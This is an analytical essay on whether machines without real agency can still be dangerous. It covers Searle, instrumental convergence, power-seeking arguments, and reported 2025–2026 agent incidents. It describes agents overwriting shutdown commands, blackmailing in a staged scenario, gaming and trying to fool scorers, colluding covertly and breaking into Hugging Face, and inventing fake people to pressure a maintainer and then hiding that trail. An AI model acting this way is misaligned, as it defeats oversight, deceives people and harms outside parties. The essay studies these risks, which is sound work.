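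A defender of the argument can answer that this makes the character's behaviour real but does not make it the behaviour of an agent. Agents usually keep their aims for a while, whereas a few words in a prompt can replace a chatbot's character with its opposite. This objection is strong for a chatbot whose character users can change at will. It is weaker where developers have trained a model to keep one character, or where the instructions for a long task maintain the same goal throughout. Researchers can therefore measure how stable an AI agent's aims are, and the answer may differ from one system to another.

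Shanahan's observation that one model can play many characters can also be used to defend machine minds. In reply to Searle, Cole imagined one program that answers questions in Chinese and in Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, so that neither speaker could be identical with the machine that runs them both. He concluded that a mind is something more abstract than the machine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives video-game characters and ChatGPT as familiar models of such virtual agents. Shanahan's observation doesn't settle whether there is no agent in the machine or whether each character is one. Saying that there is no agent seems more natural when a character only talks, but when it books flights, notices that a payment has failed and tries another card, treating the character as an agent is at least as useful for predicting what will happen next.

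Role play therefore gives us a reason not to attribute beliefs, desires or blame to the underlying model based on what a chatbot tells us. We can still take the intentional stance, since the easiest way to predict a chatbot is often to consider what its character believes and wants. The argument applies to models that learned to speak by imitating human writing, but not to a program that learned chess by playing against itself, which has no character to play but still works toward checkmate.

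## Does the fear need that kind of agency?

Suppose that Searle is right and no computer will ever have a real desire. His conclusion that superintelligent computers won't kill us "all by themselves" still needs a further step, from what machines lack to what they can do. Roughly, he argued:

1. A superintelligent computer would be dangerous by itself only if it set out to destroy us from malicious motives.
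2. Those motives would have to be real, and only conscious beings have real motives.
3. Computers are not conscious.
4. So superintelligent computers are not dangerous by themselves.

The Chinese room and related arguments support Searle's claims about motives and consciousness, but not his premise that only malice would make a computer dangerous. He seems to have taken that premise for granted, and his own examples cast doubt on it, because a nonconscious computer that can fly an airplane can also crash it.

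Searle could fairly answer that such a crash is an accident, or the work of whoever wrote the program. To refute him, his critics need to describe a machine that, without any real motive, pursues a harmful aim nobody gave it.

### Desires with a "z" in front

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström tries to describe one while accepting the Chinese room argument for the sake of discussion. He starts from Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip could in principle duplicate everything a human brain does outwardly. A person can form new desires, such as for Manchester United to win the league or even to wipe out humanity. On Searle's view, a computer duplicate of that person would have no real desires. But something in the duplicate must cause the behaviour that desires cause in the original, or the two would not behave alike.

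Häggström calls these states z-desires. The "z" stands for "zombie", which is what philosophers call a being that behaves like a person but feels nothing. If the original can come to want humanity gone, the duplicate can come to z-want it. Searle has to accept this or take back his admission.

For readers who find copied brains too speculative, Häggström turns to chess. A chess program tunes the function it uses to value positions by playing many fast games against versions of itself. It may come to give a high value to positions that combine certain pawn structures with both rooks on the c-file, the third column of the board. It will then tend to move its rooks there, although no programmer told it to. It has only z-desires, not real desires, about winning or about rooks, and it still beats the best human players. Häggström calls the z- prefix "utterly inconsequential". He asks why a superintelligence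 that z-wants paper clips could not form a z-desire to remove the people who stand in its way, as the chess program formed one about its rooks.

The copied brain shows that Searle cannot rule out a murderous machine on principle, but it gives no evidence about whether anyone will build one. The chess program is better evidence because it exists and forms subsidiary aims that nobody chose, though an aim like doubling rooks is very different from wiping out humanity.

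Hibbard objects to Searle's remark, in the same review, that if the inner processes of an artificial brain are wrong, its behaviour is "irrelevant". He thinks Searle has this backwards, and points out that Google worked hard to design safety into its self-driving cars. Searle was writing about projects to recreate the brain, and behaviour may well be irrelevant to whether such a project has produced a mind. But it is highly relevant to whether a machine is safe for the people around it, such as pedestrians near a self-driving car.

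MIRI makes the point with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Searle denied that Deep Blue had literally played chess, because it was not conscious of anything. MIRI imagines a person trapped on a giant board where Deep Blue steers a robotic knight that can crush people. That person will care which outcomes Deep Blue tends to bring about and how good it is at bringing them about, not whether it meets a definition of "chess player". In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call it a common misconception that a misaligned AI could pose no threat unless it was conscious. They argue that developers train AI systems to behave strategically, whether or not the systems consciously strategise.

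### What a defender of Searle can say

The obvious reply to Häggström is that the c-file is on the chessboard. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, develops this reply. People define a chess program's search space, which is the set of positions and moves it can consider. Even if we take the intentional stance and say that the program wants to win, that goal means nothing outside the search space. With more computing power, the program would examine more chess positions, but it would never consider threatening its opponent, because that isn't a move in chess.

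This is right about ordinary chess programs. But the post concedes that a program with a wider search space could well find harmful tactics, and that if someone teaches chess to a military drone that can identify and kill people, nobody should be surprised when it kills its opponent. This concession applies to much more today than it did in 2018. A language-model agent can consider roughly anything one can do by typing commands into a computer. People still set its limits, but they have set them very wide, and their width doesn't depend on whether the agent's desires are real.

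Another reply draws on Searle's view, from his exchange with Floridi in The New York Review of Books, that the information in computers exists only because of conscious minds. A z-desire might then be only a convenient description of what a program has done so far. If a woman really wants to win, we expect her to look for another plan when her usual one is blocked. A description of a program's past behavior gives us no such reason to expect anything of it in new circumstances.

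It does give a reason for caution about predictions. But we can find out whether a program looks for another way by blocking its usual one. A good chess program looks for another way in almost every game when its usual one is blocked. If it keeps finding new routes to checkmate, we can predict that it will find more, whatever we think its states are.

Nobody knows what consciousness is for, so MIRI concedes that a machine might need something like human consciousness to plan as well as we do. If so, machines without consciousness will never become superintelligent, and there will be nothing to fear from them. This position is possible, but Searle can't easily adopt it, because he has granted that a silicon chip without consciousness might do outwardly everything a brain does.

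### Why a chess robot would guard its switch

Häggström's paper-clip machine z-wants people out of the way because this helps it make paper clips. This reasoning is an example of instrumental convergence, the thesis that very different goals make the same means useful. Omohundro (2008), an American computer scientist, introduced it with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

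Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, assumes little about the robot. He defines an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, and says it doesn't matter what the goal is or how the system works inside.

Some invented numbers show how the argument works. A robot scores one point for each game of chess it wins and picks whichever action has the highest expected score. It wins ten games a day. Its engineer plans to switch it off for good tonight. The robot can play all day, or it can spend half the day trying to disable the switch, with a 20 per cent chance of success. If it succeeds, it will play for another 1,000 days. The expected scores are:

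play all day: 10

disable the switch: 5 + (0.2 × 10 × 1,000) = 2,005.

So the robot goes for the switch. Even a one in 1,000 chance of success would be enough, because 5 + 10 is still more than 10. The calculation doesn't depend on chess. The numbers would be the same if the robot scored a point for each cup of coffee it fetched or each stamp it sorted, at ten a day.

The same comparison yields other means. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) argues that the robot would play better with more computing power and with money for chess tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks. It would also resist an engineer who tried to make it care about checkers, because that would lead it to play less chess. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016) adds that copying itself would let the robot play more chess. Nick Bostrom generalised the idea in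 2012. He called a means convergent if it would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents would probably pursue such means.

The robot needs only minimal agency, meaning that it steers towards high scores and finds a way round what obstructs them. It doesn't need to be conscious, to be alive or to deserve blame, and it doesn't value its own survival. It will still disable the switch because staying on lets it play more chess, even if Ezequiel Di Paolo is right that an AI without a body to maintain can't care about surviving. Minimal agency isn't sufficient, since a thermostat has it and will never guard its switch. The robot also needs to be able to predict what the switch does and to have some way of reaching it, but those are matters of intelligence and opportunity.

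Omohundro's wording is more open to the charge of anthropomorphism than his reasoning is. He writes that the robot would behave like "a paranoid human sociopath fixated on chess", which compares it to a person although his argument doesn't need the comparison. The projection claim is a fair criticism here of how people present the idea, but not of the arithmetic, which involves no paranoia.

The arithmetic depends on the goal. If only today's games counted, disabling the switch would score 5 and leaving it alone would score 10, so the robot would play on until the engineer came. If the designers subtracted 10,000 points for interfering with the switch, the robot would leave it alone. Omohundro allows for this. He calls these tendencies "drives" and says that systems will act on them unless something explicitly contradicts them. Defenders of instrumental convergence and their critics mainly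 disagree about how often that happens.

The argument also depends on a system consistently picking whatever scores highest, and many systems don't. Omohundro responds with an example of circular preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles, wasting time and money without ending up better off by their own standards. He expects an AI that can improve itself to find and remove such flaws until it behaves much like an ideal maximiser. This is plausible for some flaws, but a system could keep losing a little money this way without much harm, and nobody has shown that language-model agents are becoming more like ideal maximisers.

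### What we can predict without knowing the goal

If almost any goal makes power useful, we might predict that an AI will seek power without knowing what its goal is. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, works out mathematically how far this is true. He represents complete ignorance of an agent's goals by drawing them at random, with no outcome favoured over another in advance. For the sake of the mathematics, he assumes that the agent always chooses what best serves those goals, though he is sceptical of arguments that every well-optimised agent will do so. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of chances of outcomes, that it can bring about.

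The thesis holds in simple cases. If one position lets an agent do everything that another does and more, a random agent is more likely than not to choose it, since the agent loses nothing and may gain. If the position extends what the agent can do in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, and will even run a small risk to get it. Survival comes close to such a case, because an agent that survives can usually get whatever would have happened without it by doing nothing, and it has other options too.

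Most real choices involve giving something up, and here the prediction can fail. Suppose that a town picks one of four candidates for mayor by lot. An official can take one of two jobs. In the first, he may strike out one candidate, and the other three then have equal chances. In the second, he may raise one candidate's chance to a half, which leaves the other three with a sixth each. The job he should prefer depends on what he wants. (The mayor is an invented illustration, but the chances follow Tarsney's proof.) If a good result is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the expected values are:

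| What the official wants | Strike out one candidate | Favour one candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone except one candidate | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one candidate | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Neither job simply gives him more power. Tarsney proves that we cannot use any complete ranking of positions by power to work out what an agent with unknown goals is likely to choose. We would need to know at least whether the agent is easy or hard to please.

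The problem shrinks when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find that power attractive, unless it already expects to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice too much to try for it. In a world where many agents keep each other in check, as states and companies do now, instrumental convergence might be rather uninformative.

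Tarsney also notes that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would happily accept what any other suggested, each has complete power over the toppings. Agents come into conflict over power when they want different things and won't give way.

The claim that a machine would resist being switched off is therefore stronger than the claim that it would take over the world. Staying on is close to the simple case, whereas a takeover involves large risks and rules out whatever the machine might have gained from people. Tarsney says that he has defended only one premise of the argument for catastrophe and isn't sure how much weight to give the whole argument. But he adds that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligence seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

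### From useful to catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) accepts that power would help with many goals but denies that the fear follows. He writes that money would help him too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. To fear a catastrophe, one has to believe what Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue power to the point of permanently and catastrophically disempowering humanity. He argues that neither the informal case nor the mathematical one establishes this claim.

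The informal case is that developers will probably fail to give AI the goals they intend. Thorstad replies that most failures would be small. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would be misaligned but harmless. A catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about what happens to humanity, or so much about something else that it gives humanity hardly any weight.

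Thorstad grants that training does produce odd goals. One agent, rewarded for minimising the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another, trained to open chests with keys, hoarded keys. But he points out that many such examples involve very simple systems, and that language models understand fairly well what people mean. Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours to test cancer drugs faster. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would do what Russell described. It answered that it would not, in order to avoid unnecessary harm.

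The test is good evidence that the model understood the instruction, which weakens the comparison with a literal-minded genie. But it is poor evidence of what a system would do with access to laboratories, since a helpful character would give that answer in conversation however the system behaved elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues also point out that an AI might recognise what its designers wanted and still follow the objective they gave it.

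Thorstad's reassurance also differs from Searle's. Searle says we are safe because machines have no motives, whereas Thorstad expects capable machines to have moral understanding that restrains them. If machines have only z-desires, any scruples they have are only z-scruples, which would protect us as well as real ones for the reason Häggström gives about chess. But someone who thinks machines can't really care about anything should not assume they will show mercy, and needs to ask whether anyone has built restraint into them.

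The mathematical case rests on theorems by Alexander Turner and colleagues, published in 2021. In Thorstad's account of one of their examples, a program can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down for ever. Only the rooms lead to further states. If shutdown is worth 3 points to the program and no other state is worth more than 2, the program will shut down. If shutdown swaps values with a state in the right-hand room, the program will go right instead. Shutdown is only one of several states that could hold the highest value, so most ways of shuffling the values favour staying on. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the best strategies also tend to gather resources to the detriment of other agents.

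One of the three difficulties Thorstad raises is that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. A program whose goal is to save the whales also has a reason to keep running. Turner and colleagues define power as being well placed to achieve one's goals, and an agent can seek that kind of power for benign ends.

Another objection is that, if the number of available states matters so much, developers could replace the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which Thorstad calls Dreamland, where the program does nothing but count sheep. The theorem implies that most ways of shuffling the values would then favour going to Dreamland and staying there. If that would work, the danger is easy to remove. If it wouldn't, because a clever program would see that all the states in Dreamland are much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what clever programs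 do.

The last difficulty he raises is that we can't learn about an agent's actual values by shuffling them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list increases the number of shuffles that favour crime, but it doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

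That is a convincing objection to inferring what an AI will probably want from the number of things it could want. It doesn't settle how reliably training produces the values developers intend, and Barnett and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares on that question. Thorstad has shown that some leading arguments for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit fall short, but not that the claim is false. None of his objections relies on machines lacking desires or consciousness.

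### Is the wish for power a projection?

In a passage that MIRI quotes, Steven Pinker supports his complaint about "alpha-male psychology" by arguing that "being smart is not the same as wanting something". He attributes the ambitions of history's megalomaniacs to natural selection, which shaped certain circuits in one species of primate, rather than to intelligence itself. He suggests that AI might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no urge to dominate. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, similarly argues that the drive to dominate evolved in social species such as ours and that a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in.

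This is a good objection to the fear of malice, and it doesn't depend on Searle's view of consciousness. Even if machines could hate, nobody has given a reason why intelligence alone would make them hateful. People who expect a clever machine to resent its masters are probably imagining how they would feel in its place.

MIRI accepts that intelligence doesn't determine an agent's final goals. But agents with different final goals can have reason to take the same intermediate steps. The chess robot and a coffee robot, for example, would both disable the switch. On this account, an agent wants power because more power would serve its goal, not because of testosterone or intelligence. Such a machine would need the ability to find new means to a goal, which is how Pinker himself defines intelligence.

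His principle is also less reassuring than he thinks. If being smart is not the same as wanting something, then it is not the same as wanting people to be safe. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's example of someone who builds a hydroelectric dam and floods an anthill without any malice towards ants or any alpha-male desire to dominate them.

MIRI's comparison with an invasive species is weaker. Such a species can drive its competitors to extinction without hating them, because it has evolved good strategies for seizing resources, so the example does show that harm needs no hatred. But natural selection shaped the species by favoring ancestors that multiplied, so the example can't show that a machine with a different history would also grab whatever it can. Pinker and LeCun can fairly say that such comparisons reintroduce evolved ambition into the argument.

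They can make the same objection to the chess robot. It goes for the switch because its only goal is to keep winning games without end, and such a goal may owe more to stories about obsessives than to anything engineers would build. Melanie Mitchell's objection about the person sent for coffee is similar. To that extent the objection bears on the fear of indifference, because it gives a reason to doubt that real systems will have goals like the robot's. But it doesn't show that the robot is impossible, and training rather than evolution will determine which goals real systems have.

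### The four fears again

Whether a fear makes sense and whether it is likely to come true are separate matters. Nobody can coherently fear that the number seven will rob them. It is perfectly coherent to fear that a meteorite will hit one's house, and nobody should lose sleep over it. If machines lack full agency, the four fears come out as follows:

| Fear | What the machine must have | If machines lack full agency |
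|---|---|---|
| Malice | Motives of its own | Incoherent as a fear of real hatred |
| Indifference | Minimal agency, with foresight and the means to act | Coherent |
| Accident | No agency | Coherent |
| Human use | No agency | Coherent |

Even the verdict on malice is only partly reassuring. Häggström's duplicate of a murderous person would have only z-malice, and a language model with tools that plays a vengeful character might have less than that, but either could do what a hateful agent would do. If Searle's argument works, running a program isn't enough to make a computer hate us. It doesn't rule out a computer acting as if it hated us, though Pinker and LeCun give some reason to think this is unlikely unless people train or instruct it to.

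Searle's argument does not answer the fear of indifference at all. How likely the danger is remains hard to judge, because it depends on how open-ended the goals of future systems are, how much restraint developers train into them, and how much power they can obtain. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger very seriously, say it remains uncertain whether a superintelligence's goals would conflict with ours. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also quote Rose Hadshar's conclusion from the same year that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The behaviour of AI agents when they meet an obstacle is better evidence than either the thought experiments or the survey.

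Accidents with familiar kinds of software are certain to happen, though their size is uncertain. Some of the dangers from human actions that Rendall and colleagues describe don't require a very capable machine. A government might attack first if it believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage from superintelligence, and it would be just as likely to do so if the belief was false.

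## What AI agents did in 2025 and 2026, and how to describe it

In 2025 most of the evidence about how AI agents deal with obstacles came from staged experiments. When researchers told agents to beat a strong chess program, some agents altered the record of the board instead. Models ordered to shut down partway through a set of maths problems sometimes overwrote the command. In a fictional office, a model acting as an assistant blackmailed an employee after reading an email about the employee's affair.

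Some researchers took such results as signs that AI agents were scheming, that is, covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, warned that this research was repeating the mistakes of an earlier generation of researchers.

### The chimpanzee who asked for an orange

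In the 1970s several research teams thought they were teaching apes to use language. A chimpanzee named Washoe, seeing a swan for the first time, made the signs for "water" and "bird". Francine Patterson, who raised the gorilla Koko and called herself Koko's mother, announced that language no longer belonged to humans alone. Herb Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would interpret for him among apes in the African forest.

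Terrace then recorded and counted Nim's signs. The videos showed that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting him to make the right signs. His most famous "sentence", 16 signs long, was a jumble of requests for an orange. The data fitted a more mundane explanation, that Nim made signs for things he liked until somebody gave him one. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

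Summerfield and colleagues find similar faults in research on scheming. They say it relies on striking anecdotes, often lacks a comparison group, doesn't make clear what would count as scheming, and uses words such as "pretending" that go beyond the data. In the chess study, they accept that OpenAI's model o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. But the study also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, and such moves may just be bad ones. In the shutdown study, the models had conflicting instructions. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another was better, might waver in the same way, and no one would be alarmed.

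The dessert example is a good reason to doubt that these models want to survive. It gives less reassurance about what they might do, because wavering over a shutdown command can be dangerous even if the cause is as mundane as it is for wavering over desserts. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better methods because they take the danger seriously.

Their criticism of the blackmail study is harder to answer. The researchers wrote a story that put the model under strong pressure and closed off other ways to reach its goal. The result shows that a model can produce blackmail, but gives little evidence of how often one would do so outside such a story.

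### Two tests in July 2026

In July 2026, agents in two tests did harmful things that nobody had written into a story. One test, run by OpenAI, used ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were not supposed to be able to contact each other. Many had impossible tasks. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw.

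Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to leave each other messages and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

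The agents were apparently trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring them. Within hours of setting up their message board, they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a scorer to read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had got its flag in the wrong way. OpenAI had not set up that check, so they could have got full marks by handing in the flags. Instead they spent days looking for ways to fool it, and broke into Hugging Face hoping to learn more about it.

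Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded that it should continue. METR found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models attempted simulated hacking challenges, with open internet access and the developers' cyber safety filters switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action on the live internet against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of those actions, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took no such actions in their 44 runs combined.

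In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI found no evidence that any of the 19 actions did real harm. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task appear to have no permitted solution, but in others the agent acted this way despite having the instructions it needed. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. A second testing organisation reported similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

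The complaint about contrived stories mostly doesn't apply here, since nobody had suggested Hugging Face or the fake identities to the agents. Some of the other complaints do apply. METR studied agents that had found the message board, so its figures don't show how often the tens of thousands of others would have behaved this way. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 that AISI reported came mainly from one agent's sustained effort, so they are closer to one long incident than to 17 short ones.

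METR also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, although about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on that model. METR says its AI analysts often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and may have exaggerated how impressive and coordinated the agents were. Patterson's collaborators made a similar accusation about her work with Koko.

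### Rewards, plans and revolts

The most cautious description of the break-in refers only to training and reward. On this account, training rewarded the models for high scores, so they produce the kinds of steps that raised scores before. If so, they should cheat most when honest work can't score, and changing the rewards should change the behaviour. The account may also explain why at least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in falsifying the record of their actions but seemed unconcerned about their written reasoning, which a scorer with the full record could also have read. METR suggests that they may have been unconcerned because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning.

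The account of what training rewarded is still a guess, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced it. Reward is also a better explanation for why the agents chased a score than for why they held back flags that would have earned one, since an animal that tried things until it got a treat, as Nim seems to have done, would have handed in the flag.

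The unused flags are much easier to explain in terms of goals and plans. The agents wanted to pass, believed that the scorer would reject the flags, and looked for a way round it. This explanation predicts that they would have handed in the flags if someone had convinced them that there was no such check, and that they would give up on Hugging Face if they found nothing useful there. One of the main organisers on the message board seemed to lose interest after finding no link to its task, though its record ends soon afterwards. These systems therefore had at least minimal agency, and in that sense the no-agency claim is false of them.

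But talk of goals can make the agents sound more single-minded than they were. METR had an AI sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and most had several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
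| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers | 21 |

METR did not check these classifications in detail. It says agents often attacked without a clear plan for how the attack would help, and were looking broadly for something interesting.

It is also unclear whose goals these were. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on the same internal OpenAI model, yet they behaved differently. One recognised the attack as malicious and stayed out of it. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a post about METR's report, asked for that agent's name so that "virtuous agents are honored and remembered". Another agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the ground that it would manipulate a real person. Judging by its name on the message board, this agent had also found the first way into Hugging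 Face's servers. A single model can produce agents that behave this differently, so it is risky to infer the model's character from any one of them.

Describing AI agents as rebels attributes a motive to them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* did this in its headline about the AISI case, although it reported that the agents had not broken out of AISI's sandboxes, the closed environments that isolate a test from other systems. If the agents in either test had been rebelling, they would probably have hidden from people, turned on those in charge or fought to keep running. METR found that its agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from humans. When Hugging Face locked them out, one took the error for an overloaded server and decided to wait. Some volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs.

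"Escape" is a fair word for part of what OpenAI's agents did, since they got round the barriers between them and reached outside systems. The word is misleading if it suggests that they wanted to be free. Calling it rebellion also leaves out that people set the impossible tasks, allowed open internet access and did not put filters in place. AISI says that its agent acted, fundamentally, to complete the task.

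In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior". The term fits AISI's case, because nobody had specifically told the agent not to manipulate people. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because a literal-minded genie keeps to the wording of a wish, whereas OpenAI's agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw and put enormous effort into getting round them.

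### What a lie shows

AISI's agent invented people to influence a real one. This looks like deception, but an output can look deceptive even if nothing in the machine selected it to mislead. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a system that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it will trade on inside information and one to decide whether it will admit this. A quarter of the time, the system states that it will trade and keep quiet. That statement looks like a plan, but it is the result of chance rather than an attempt to affect what anyone believes.

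Shkolnikov lists four mistakes researchers can make. They can take a later report as proof of an earlier choice, or mistake a randomly drawn answer for the one the model favoured. They can assume that a model that favours a falsehood does so in order to mislead someone. They can also credit the model with a strategy that came from its prompt or training text.

He tested these distinctions on two freely available models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. In one experiment he told a model to choose secretly from ten options and reply only "DONE". When he later asked what it had chosen, the answers were spread over all ten. As in Shanahan's game of twenty questions, no run contained a hidden choice, because the text before that question was identical in every run. When the text named a secret choice, the models assigned it a probability of about 99.9 per cent.

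Another experiment found something closer to deception. The model played a trader who had used an inside tip and was then asked about it. Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher when the manager did not already know about it, and Qwen's was 13 points higher. So the chance to mislead someone made the models favour a false answer more, though the effect depended heavily on the question's wording. For Gemma, it was 59 points when the question was phrased positively and 8 when it was phrased negatively.

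The models were much less likely to deceive when they had to work out the tactic themselves. In one condition, Shkolnikov told them to protect the trader's gains and said that an honest report would lose them. Adding an explicit instruction to hide the tip raised concealment by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

Shkolnikov says that, as far as he knows, no experiment has shown that a deceptive objective was a model's own rather than supplied from outside. He applies the same reasoning to the Hugging Face incident, where the prompt supplied the objective and the surrounding software kept calling the model until the task was over. He considers the incident strong evidence that such systems are hard to control, but not evidence of malicious or deceptive agency in the models.

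Shkolnikov seems right about malice. But the prompt asked the agents to use one particular flaw, and they tried to pass by any route, so their objective was not quite the one in the prompt. AISI's case is a bigger problem for his argument, because AISI says it never instructed the agent to deceive anyone. Shkolnikov could answer that the training text is full of swindlers. That might explain where the tactic came from, but the maintainer would still have had to deal with the fake identities.

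### Would the goal survive a change of task?

A goal that a model carried from one task to another would be more worrying than one that came from a prompt, because it could cause trouble where nobody expected it. Shkolnikov says that such a goal would have to persist when the prompt and test conditions change. If it disappears when researchers remove the software that keeps the agent going, it came from the software. A model that keeps going without the software doesn't necessarily have such a goal, since a language model writes until it produces a signal to stop.

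Suppose a researcher suspects that a model pursues high scores whatever its task. She could give it scored tasks unrelated to hacking, put it in different roles, and set up tasks where cheating spoils something else the prompt asked for. If the model cheated throughout, the prompt would no longer be a good explanation for the cheating. She could then convince the model that nobody would score the next task. A model that was after the score should stop cheating, while one that merely had a habit of cheating would carry on. She would also need to count how often the model cheated in each test and compare it with a model trained differently.

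Such tests will be hard to run on the internal model behind most of the agents at Hugging Face. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and METR could not query it.

METR's report contains two hints that the agents had lasting goals. Several researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May 2026, but a message board could serve many different goals. Helping each other is a better candidate for a goal beyond the task. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which their original instructions did not ask them to do. However, they were answering requests from other agents, and one researcher noted that their training had included some collaboration. To find out whether this is a lasting goal, researchers would have to test whether the model helps other agents in quite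 different work, even when this hurts its own chances of success.

Good behaviour in one setting is also weak evidence of good behaviour in another. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes research by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic in which safety training made a model behave well in chat-like conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

### Learning from stories about AI

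MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that a model that learned to cheat for rewards went on to misbehave in other ways. This wider misbehaviour disappeared if the model had also been trained on documents that broke the association between that kind of cheating and bad behaviour in general.

If so, stories about murderous machines might teach machines to be murderous. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested a milder version of this idea. They compared four versions of a fairly small language model, with 6.9 billion adjustable connections, that differed in what their training text contained about AI. The baseline was trained on ordinary web text. The second version's text was filtered to remove most discussion of AI, along with hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The other two were trained on the ordinary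 text plus invented documents, such as research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots, in which AIs faced high-stakes choices. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the total, and the AIs in them behaved badly in one version's set and well in the other's.

The researchers then gave each model 4,174 questions with two possible answers, one of which was harmful but useful to an AI with goals of its own. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The invented documents dealt with situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 tested whether any effect extended to situations the documents didn't cover.

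| What the model had read | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The extra documents about bad AI had a small effect, and only in the situations they described. Removing the ordinary discussion of AI had a larger effect, which suggests that what people already write about AI makes models choose worse. But the filter removed sober discussion as well as horror stories, so the result doesn't show that myths are the cause. Papers warning about deceptive AI might worsen models' choices as much as films about killer robots do.

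The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect. Many of them describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Adding stories like these worked much better than removing frightening ones, so writers who worry about AI don't need to keep quiet.

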